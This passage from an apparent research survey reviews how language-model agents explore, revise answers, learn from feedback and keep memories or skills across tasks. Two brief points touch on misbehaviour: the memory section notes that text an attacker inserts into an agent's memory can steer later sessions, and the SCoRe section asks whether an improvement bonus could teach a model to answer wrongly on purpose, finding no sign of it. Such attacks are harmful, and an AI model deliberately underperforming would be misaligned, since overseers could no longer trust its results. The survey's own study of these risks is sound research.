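The names of the options can also discourage exploration. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, measured how much reward an agent missed, on a scale from 0 for always choosing the best of three options to 1 for always choosing the worst. When the options had meaningless names, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, close to the UCB algorithm's 0.15. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", it scored 0.79. The misleading names raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score much less, from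 0.15 to 0.27. Negative rewards made models more willing to switch, apparently because they treated a negative number as a sign of failure even when every option gave negative rewards.

Models can settle just as quickly on which agent to delegate to. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model chose between two agents to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds. It usually committed to one within a few rounds, often the worse one.

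### Unfamiliar games and trained exploration

The strongest evidence on whether language models can explore comes from puzzle games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of these games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing for the first time. People can solve all the games, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

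By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly closed the gap. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. When the system also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.6% at the same effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change that had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

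The gap between 62.7% and 98.6% suggests that the notes left out much of what the model had worked out, which is a risk for any agent that carries only a short reflection forward. It also complicates the finding that history hinders exploration. The results may differ because a move in a puzzle game tests a guess about the rules immediately and exactly, while an experiment on one protein reveals little about the vast number of others. The models also differed, since Akke and colleagues tested earlier ones such as GPT-5.4.

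A frozen model can also explore well if the surrounding program makes it test its beliefs. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and revise the program when the predictions were wrong. This agent can discover an error after any move, whereas a Reflexion agent looks for one only after an attempt fails.

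Others have trained models to explore. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) kept the reflections between attempts but used reinforcement learning over whole series of attempts, rewarding long-term success. An early attempt can then be worthwhile for what it reveals, even if it fails. The resulting agents outperformed those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on WebShop, where Reflexion had stalled. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) had agents explore an environment before starting the task, which brought consistent gains once the models had been trained to explore.

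### What recent agents keep

The cycle of acting, checking and revising is the part of Reflexion that has lasted best. Coding agents such as the one Tayal and colleagues describe still follow it. Many agents also carry notes forward or replace a long history with a summary. These notes and summaries partly serve the purpose of a reflection, but an agent can write them at any time, not just after a failure.

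Adding a separate reflection step to a newer model may bring no benefit. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested six models on 250 requests to control several household devices and scored how closely the commands matched the correct ones. Five of the six did slightly worse with Reflexion than with a single attempt, but the differences were within the margin of error. On 25 harder cases, such as recovering from a power failure, three models improved and three got worse, again with overlapping margins of error.

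Their version differs from the original in ways that may have weakened it. The agent reflected partway through an attempt and continued from there, without ever starting over. In the published algorithm, the score also stays at zero once the evaluator has found a fault, so the agent writes a new reflection after every later action, even the correct ones.

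## Where feedback comes from and how much it can teach

The feedback an agent receives limits how useful its reflections can be. An agent told only that it failed has to search the whole trajectory for its mistake, but one told that the third step is wrong can go straight to it. The source of the feedback also matters, because a test suite or a game can expose an error that the model did not notice, while a model that criticises its own answer may repeat the error that led to it.

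### How much a piece of feedback rules out

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that learns from feedback given in words. In each round, the agent chooses an action and receives feedback, but never sees the reward the action earns. It must work out from the feedback which action earns the most.

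The agent chooses among hypotheses, which are texts that describe the problem fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback that would follow it. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might describe a user's tastes. A verifier compares each hypothesis with the feedback and returns a penalty between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the two are consistent. Suppose the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent bets on heads and the feedback is "match", this rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two. A fuller comment, such as "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails", could be evidence against 0.5.

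Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, before each action, the earlier feedback has not distinguished between two hypotheses that predict clearly different rewards for that action. It is roughly the number of times a reward can still differ from what the agent predicted. The dimension is small when feedback eliminates many hypotheses at once, and infinite when the feedback is random text, which eliminates none.

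Their main example is a solution with *L* steps, where each step has |*S*| options and only one complete sequence is correct. The last column of the table is for five steps with ten options each.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Difficulty grows in proportion to | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | \|*S*\|^*L* | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | \|*S*\| × *L* | 50 |
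| Correction of the first error | *L* | 5 |
| The full correct solution | a constant | 1 |

These figures ignore constant factors, but here one can count the worst case directly. With only pass or fail, an agent may fail 99,999 times before it finds the solution. If it learns the position of the first error, it knows that all the earlier steps are right, and each failure eliminates one option for that step. It then fails at most nine times per step, or 45 times in all. With corrections it fails at most five times, and with a full solution at most once.

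By far the largest saving comes from learning where the first error is, which is the credit assignment problem again. A Reflexion agent has to guess where that error is, so it gets this saving only when it guesses correctly.

Xu and colleagues also proved that comments are no harder to learn from than rewards, as measured by their dimension, if the verifier can use the comments to separate any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Comments that fail this condition may still be enough. For example, if the feedback names only the best action, the agent can succeed at once without learning what any other action is worth. The dimension can be infinite in such a case, so a high value does not prove that a problem is hard.

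### The assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses

The theory requires the agent to have a verifier and to be able to work out how much reward each action would bring under any hypothesis. The feedback may be noisy, but on average the true hypothesis must receive the lowest penalty. Above all, the true hypothesis must be among those the agent considers. Otherwise, the agent can only settle on the false one that fits best.

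In principle, this last assumption is weak. Xu and colleagues allow a hypothesis to be program code, or a list of numbers with instructions for decoding it, so even the printed weights of a neural network would qualify. But a language model could not use billions of numbers by reading them. In practice, the hypotheses are short texts that a model can write and apply, and the guarantee covers only problems that such texts can describe. The theory therefore addresses how quickly an agent can find an adequate text when one exists and the agent can use it.

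The algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, HELiX, repeats three steps:

1. Discard the hypotheses that fit the feedback clearly worse than the best one does.
2. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts, and take the action that would earn it.

The third step makes the agent explore, much as the UCB bonus does in bandit problems. If the optimistic hypothesis is right, the agent earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the feedback can help eliminate it. Xu and colleagues proved that the total reward the agent misses over *T* rounds grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), multiplied by the square root of the dimension and a factor for the size of the hypothesis space. The average reward missed per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

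To run HELiX with a language model, the researchers had the model write several separate lines of thought as hypotheses and propose the best action for each. A model then scored every action under every hypothesis. In tests on *Battleship* and *Minesweeper* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX collected more reward in both games than an agent that wrote one hypothesis and acted on it. The advantage was large in *Minesweeper*, where gathering information is essential. HELiX did worse without the second step.

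The baseline wrote only one hypothesis per move, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. The games also suit the theory unusually well, because a few lines of text can describe a hidden board exactly.

### The model as its own critic

When no outside source of feedback exists, developers can ask the model to provide it. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one frozen model produces an answer, writes feedback on it and then writes a new version, with all the earlier versions and feedback still in its context. It repeats this for up to four rounds, stopping early if it finds nothing to change. Examples in the prompt show it how to name a specific fault and a remedy. When a program used a loop to add the numbers from 1 to *N*, the model wrote that the loop was slow and suggested the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

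The method greatly improved some kinds of writing. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first versions 74.6% of the time. Specific feedback mattered most when ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite opinion. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with none.

On school mathematics, however, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT approved its own work on 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Madaan and colleagues found gains of more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

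### When nothing outside the model identifies the error

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the benefit depends on such outside help. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program stopped the loop as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

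| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with correct answers used to stop | Revised twice, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Unaided revision did not improve any score, though some of these differences are small and the GPT-4 figures come from samples of only 100 or 200 questions. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, and a request to find problems pushed it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of that request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none improved scores on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

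In the middle column, accuracy could only rise, because the program left every correct answer unchanged. A model could therefore improve without understanding its mistakes. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing at random among the untried options after each failure would fix half the wrong answers within two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

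The same objection applies to Reflexion's results on HotPotQA, but not to its programming results, which relied on the agent's own tests. Giving an agent a true verdict is sometimes realistic. A game, for example, ends with a result that the agent can learn from, but someone who asks a model to solve a new problem has no answer key.

Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in one of the Self-Refine experiments, where the apparent benefit of self-criticism came from a better instruction. The model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the original prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and the requirement became clear only at the feedback stage. Refinement raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the words, and refinement then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

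Criticism from other copies of the same model did no better. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, answered 83.0% of GSM8K problems correctly. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that the main difficulty in revising an answer is finding what to correct. The study gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten points that a good answer should meet. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points, reaching 31.3%, when it revised for up to five turns without feedback. When the feedback listed the points that an answer had missed, most large models passed 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4%. Some of this gain was easy, since a listed point may give away part of the answer, but the models could make most of the changes once they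 knew which ones to make.

### How well the models of 2026 correct themselves

A second attempt can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the net effect as

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*,

where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils only 2% of its right answers loses 1.9 points. To break even, it has to repair 38% of its wrong answers. Strong models therefore have little to gain from revising everything, even if they are good at it.

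Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, though not every model on every task. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. It helped some weak models a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request with 11 of the models. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral wording lowered it least.

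Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that self-correction helped much more on a task whose answers are easy to check. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Such values can be very hard to find, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. Unaided revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

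A model can also revise too readily when there is no clear test of success. In the word game *Codenames*, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Other results also suggest that the benefit of refinement depends on the task. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 kept improving through repeated refinement on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and programming, with diminishing returns. On RefineBench, which includes many free-form answers, the same model lost 0.1 points over five turns. The errors that remain in strong models may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study in which weaker models fixed a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones.

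The models tested in 2026 thus correct themselves well when they can check an answer against explicit conditions, and unreliably otherwise. This finding covers only revision after a finished answer. Models trained to reason also check their work and start again before they answer, but those corrections count towards the first score. The tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, which may make even fewer mistakes in their first answers to such questions.

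Accurate outside feedback helps only if the model acts on it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models could use a tool to check whether the web links they cited worked. In the final answers, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that had failed the check, in some cases for 14 rounds. Tayal and colleagues note that a model may also receive a correct error message and still misjudge the cause.

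### Teaching correction through the weights

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training a model to reproduce collected examples of successful corrections does little to improve its self-correction, for two reasons. The examples contain the old model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. The model also tends to learn to give the best first answer it can and then leave it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts led to the same behaviour, because on the training problems it can receive as much reward as real correction.

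Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model has to learn to improve on it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (*r₂* − *r₁*)

Here *r₁* and *r₂* are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally greater than 1. The bonus is α if the second answer corrects a wrong first answer, −α if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and zero if both answers are correct or both are wrong.

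Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After the training, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Kumar and colleagues describe the change from an 11.2-point loss to a 4.4-point gain as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong one rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On the HumanEval programming problems, training Gemini 1.0 Pro in the same way raised the share of corrections more, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

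SCoRe uses correct answers during training, but at test time the model is not told whether its answer is right, so the objection about when to stop does not apply. A bonus for improvement might teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. On MATH, first answers scored 60.0% with or without the bonus in training, which shows no sign of this.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained an agent to recover from failures in the tools it uses. Their method has three stages:

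1. Nine models attempt tasks in 557 simulated services, where a program replaces some tool results with realistic errors. Another model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes rules for recovery, 1,170 in all.
2. The model to be trained, Qwen3-8B, resumes failed attempts at the first mistake or starts them again, with a matching rule in its context. It also practises responding to corrections from a simulated user. The researchers delete the rules from the successful examples and train the model on what remains.
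3. The model practises with unreliable tools under reinforcement learning. A copy with the rules in its context rates every token, and training makes the tokens it favours more likely.

Agent-Reflex raised the average score on five tests of tool use from 40.2 to 58.6. Reflexion, which used the same base model without training it, scored 44.7. On a separate test with faulty tools and confusing users, Agent-Reflex scored 29.1, compared with 13.7 for Reflexion and 12.3 for the untrained model.

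Not all of this gain comes from learning to reflect. Agent-World, which trains in simulated services without teaching recovery, scored 53.6 on the five tool-use tests. Two methods that do teach recovery through the weights scored lower: Agent-R, which trains on repaired trajectories, scored 40.1, and NoisyAgent, which trains with unreliable tools, scored 43.4. Removing the examples that resumed an attempt at its first mistake lowered Agent-Reflex's scores on the noise tests more than removing any other component.

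Training builds the recovery rules, which start as text, into the weights, so the finished agent works without them in its context. The main comparisons do not include the untrained model with the same rules in its context, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement required training and how much the text alone could have provided.

### Training on words without turning them into a score

SCoRe and the reinforcement learning in Agent-Reflex both reduce the outcome of an attempt to a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that this discards information. One reviewer may call an answer correct but wordy, and another may call an answer concise but full of typos. Both comments might become a score of 0.8, although the answers need different changes.

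Their alternative is a feedback-conditional policy. The researchers collect a model's responses to many instructions and comments on each response. They then put the comment before the instruction and train the model to produce the response that received it. The training data can include bad responses because the comments identify them as bad. Users of the trained model put the comment they want the response to earn, such as "correct, efficient and compact", before their instruction.

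For an instruction *x*, a response *o* and a comment *c*, the policy that training aims at is

π(*o* | *x*, *c*) ∝ π_ref(*o* | *x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*, *o*),

where π_ref is the original model and *p* is the probability that the response would receive that comment. Suppose the original model writes an efficient program 20% of the time and a slow one 80% of the time. If reviewers call the efficient program "correct and efficient" in 90% of cases and the slow one in 5%, the two products are 0.18 and 0.04. A model asked for that comment should then write the efficient program about 82% of the time.

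In a second stage, the model writes responses aimed at getting the comments that users want, receives new comments on those responses, and trains on each response paired with its new comment. If it aims for "efficient" but writes a slow program, it learns to associate that program with the criticism.

In pilot experiments, this approach matched or beat both GRPO and a method that trains only on selected good responses. It didn't need a program to check answers or a way to convert comments into scores, so it is useful for tasks where correctness is hard to define. Tayal and colleagues place it at one end of a range of training methods. At the other end is preference training, which reduces a judgement to a single number. Matching GRPO shows that training can work without numerical scores. To show that the extra detail in written comments teaches more, a method would have to consistently beat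 score-based training on the same feedback.

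## Memory: keeping lessons and skills from one task to the next

A Reflexion agent does not carry lessons from one task to the next, because its short memory holds only reflections on the task it is retrying. The designer of a longer-lasting memory must decide what the agent writes down and when, how it finds the right entry later, and how it corrects or deletes a bad one. Tayal and colleagues divide the contents of such memories into raw logs of events, general rules drawn from experience, and reusable skills.

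### Choosing what to recall

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. When a character observes something, such as an empty refrigerator, the program adds a sentence about it to that character's memory, along with the time. The full record soon becomes too long for the context. Before each decision, the program therefore scores every memory and gives the model the highest-scoring ones that fit:

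*score = recency + importance + relevance*

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the memory is created. Cleaning a room received 2, and asking someone on a date received 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program calculates how similar the two lists are.

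The program rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a student with only three memories is discussing with a classmate what to study for a chemistry test. The ratings and similarities in this example are invented.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 + 0 + 0.17 | 1.17 |
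| Teacher said the test covers acids | 48 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.67 + 0.5 + 1 | 2.17 |
| Broke up with a partner | 200 | 9 | 0.2 | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1.00 |

The teacher's remark correctly ranks first, but breakfast ranks above the break-up only because it is more recent. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, which makes the program more likely to retrieve it again. The score does not depend on whether recalling the memory has ever led to a better decision.

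The characters also draw conclusions from their memories. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model writes more general statements and adds them to the record. One character, Klaus, had to choose someone to spend an hour with. He chose the neighbour he met most often, though only in passing, when he had only raw observations to go on. He chose Maria when the record also included the conclusions that he was passionate about research and that she shared this interest.

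*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme. The scheme suits characters that only have to behave believably, but an agent that performs tasks also needs to know how good its memories are.

### Storing tested programs

Programs are easier to check than most advice. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 plays *Minecraft* by writing programs that control the character. It proposes a task that suits the agent's progress, then writes and runs a program for it. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the game's messages and any error report, and tries again. In one case, it tried to make an "acacia axe", learned from the error report that no such item existed, and rewrote the program to make a wooden axe.

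A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. The agent adds the program to its library only if the program passes this check, and moves on to another task after four failed rounds.

The system indexes each program in the library by the embedding of a short description. For each new task, GPT-3.5 suggests a general approach, and the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match that approach and the latest feedback from the game. A new program can call old ones, so complex skills can build on simple ones.

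Wang and colleagues tested the library by moving the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and giving it four new tasks, such as making a compass. With the library, it completed every task in all three attempts, after an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts but needed 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly saved work. It made more difference to AutoGPT, another agent, which failed every attempt on its own but completed 4 of 12 with Voyager's library. Three attempts per task is a small sample, but the result shows that one agent can use skills that another has written.

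### Drawing rules from successes and failures

Advice on searching a website is hard to turn into a program because every site is different. ExpeL, a system that Tayal and colleagues describe, instead stores general rules that it draws from pairs of successful and failed attempts. Comparing attempts helps with credit assignment. If two attempts are alike until one opens a customer's full order history and the other stops at the recent orders, that choice probably explains the different results. But real attempts usually differ in many ways, so the model can still pick the wrong cause.

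Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a memory that learns from both successes and failures while the agent works through a series of tasks:

1. Find the past task whose embedding is closest to that of the new one, and put the notes from it into the agent's instructions.
2. Let the agent attempt the new task, discussing before each action whether to use each note.
3. Have the same model judge whether the attempt succeeded, without showing it the correct answer.
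4. Have the model write up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. After a success, the notes explain what worked, and after a failure, how to avoid the mistake.
5. Add the notes to the memory, without merging or deleting any.

In one task, an agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at the recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With a note from an earlier task, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

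The table gives success rates on WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) and SWE-Bench Verified (500 bugs in real software projects). Synapse is an older method that stores whole trajectories.

| Model and test | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebArena | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |
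| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-Bench Verified | 34.2% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-Bench Verified | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% |

On WebArena's shopping tasks, notes from only successful attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 39.0% to 46.5%, and adding notes from failed attempts raised it to 49.7%. The model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time. These errors did little harm, since simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates.

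Ouyang and colleagues also measured the benefit of comparing attempts. They let the agent try each shopping task five times and had a model choose the best attempt. The success rate was 52.4% when the model wrote notes on each attempt separately, and 55.1% when it compared the five attempts before writing notes.

### Keeping a playbook

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent's lessons in one long playbook of short entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. After each task, the model uses one prompt to extract lessons from the attempt and another to turn them into new entries. An ordinary program then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole text.

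The counters give each entry a rough numerical value, which the memories in *Generative Agents* lacked. But these values are based on the model's assessment of what helped, not on a measured difference in reward.

The researchers tested the playbook on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to do jobs in simulated apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4 on average without a playbook and 59.4 with one built from training tasks and their correct answers. With a playbook built using only feedback from running the code, it scored 57.2. Filling the context with worked examples instead gave 46.0. Building a playbook in advance is similar to prompt optimisation, which uses a training set to search for better instructions. But the agent also scored 56.1 when it started with an empty playbook and added to it during the test.

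### How memory fails

An agent can store a wrong lesson and keep applying it. Zhang and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that keeps notes between tasks, on two financial tests, one that asked the model to label figures in documents and one that involved calculations. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 69.1% without notes. The notes raised the average to 71.8% when the system received the correct answer after each question, but lowered it to 65.4% when the system did not. Without correct answers, updating the playbook during the test also reduced accuracy on the labelling test from 70.7% to 67.3%, although it raised accuracy on the calculation test from 67.5% to 78.5%.

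ReasoningBank worked despite many wrong judgments about whether an attempt had succeeded, perhaps because websites provide other evidence. An agent that wrongly judges its attempt a success may still have seen an error message or an empty page of search results, whereas a wrongly labelled figure looks much like a correct one.

Repeated summarising can suddenly destroy an agent's memory. Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite all its notes after each task. In one AppWorld run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This is a single case, but any system that rewrites its notes from the previous version risks permanently losing whatever a rewrite leaves out.

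Smaller edits are also risky. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that a fix for a new edge case can overwrite a strategy that already worked. A playbook revised after one unusual failure may also swing back and forth instead of settling.

Retrieving more notes can make the agent perform worse. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate was 49.7% with notes from the most similar task, 46.0% with notes from two tasks, and 44.4% with notes from four, though all three rates were higher than with no memory. Each additional task was less similar to the new one, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its notes added noise or conflicting advice.

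This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who argue that models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what matters. The findings are compatible if relevance matters more than length. AppWorld tasks use the same apps, so an entry explaining one app may help with many tasks, while a note from a loosely similar shopping task may not help. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect brief instructions to work better for HotPotQA and a single rule to be enough for some puzzles.

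A stored lesson can also become false, for example when a website changes its layout. Tayal and colleagues add that an attacker who inserts text into an agent's memory can influence its behaviour in later sessions.

### What deployed agents remember

Commercial agents also have memories of this kind. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, companies freeze a model's weights when they release it, and what Claude appears to remember about a user comes from a separate database of chat information. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a memory tool from Anthropic that lets the model create, read, update and delete files that last from one conversation to the next. The model can therefore revise its notes, whereas the memories in *Generative Agents* and ReasoningBank only grow.

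Coding agents also read instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code. A typical file explains how to run the tests, which tools to use and how the project is organised. Developers can write the file or have the agent generate it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, cite a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file.

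Skills are another common format. Each is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. The agent finds a skill by its one-line description, much as Voyager retrieves programs, and can open the rest when a task needs it. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections.

### Notes by people and notes by models

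Gloaguen and colleagues tested instruction files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had already added one. Four coding agents attempted each task with no file, with a file generated by the agent's own model, and with the developers' file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was significant (*p* = 0.038). On 300 tasks from well-known repositories, generated files made almost no difference.

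The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helped raise the cost by 20% to 23% with generated files. Most generated files included an overview of the repository, but it did not help the agents reach the relevant code sooner. The files contained little that the agents needed and could not easily find themselves.

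The study measured only whether the code passed its tests, so it does not show how well the files make agents follow a team's conventions. The extra cost may depend on the setting, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which such files made agents more efficient.

Skills had much larger effects. SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, with skills that people selected for each task. Across the 18 combinations of model and agent program that Li and colleagues tested, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models have probably learned more of the procedures needed in training.

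For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills:

| Agent program and model | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues looked for the reasons in a small sample of trajectories. In 10 of 12, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In another case, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill and never produced an answer. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model's skill gave the unit of measurement as millimetres. The agent applied the conversion without question in both attempts, and the resulting mass was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The researchers later changed the scoring to accept millimetres as well, which weakens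 this example.

These cases do not fully explain the drop, since a skill that the agent never opens should barely change its score. The size of the drop also varies. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

The experiment tests something different from ReasoningBank, whose notes came from actual attempts and helped on later tasks. Here, the model wrote each skill after reading the task but was told not to solve it, so it mostly had to rely on what it already knew, and the skill gave the same model little new information. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent also used each skill immediately, on the task it was written for, so the results do not show whether lessons carry over to other tasks.

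SkillsBench also offers some evidence that a memory can contain too much. Skills with short or medium-length instructions raised success rates by about 20 points, but the longest ones raised them by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with fewer. Each group contained different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest instructions, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the gap.

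Outside a benchmark, an agent has to find the right skills for each task itself. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made SkillsBench more realistic by letting agents decide which skills to load, then adding distracting ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even though the right skills were still available.

Models can write better skills than people if a system optimises the text automatically. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench with skills produced this way, compared with 56.4% with skills people had selected and 45.5% with no skills. Skills that the model wrote without this optimisation again did slightly worse than no skills, at 42.9%.

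## Revising instructions as if they were trained parameters

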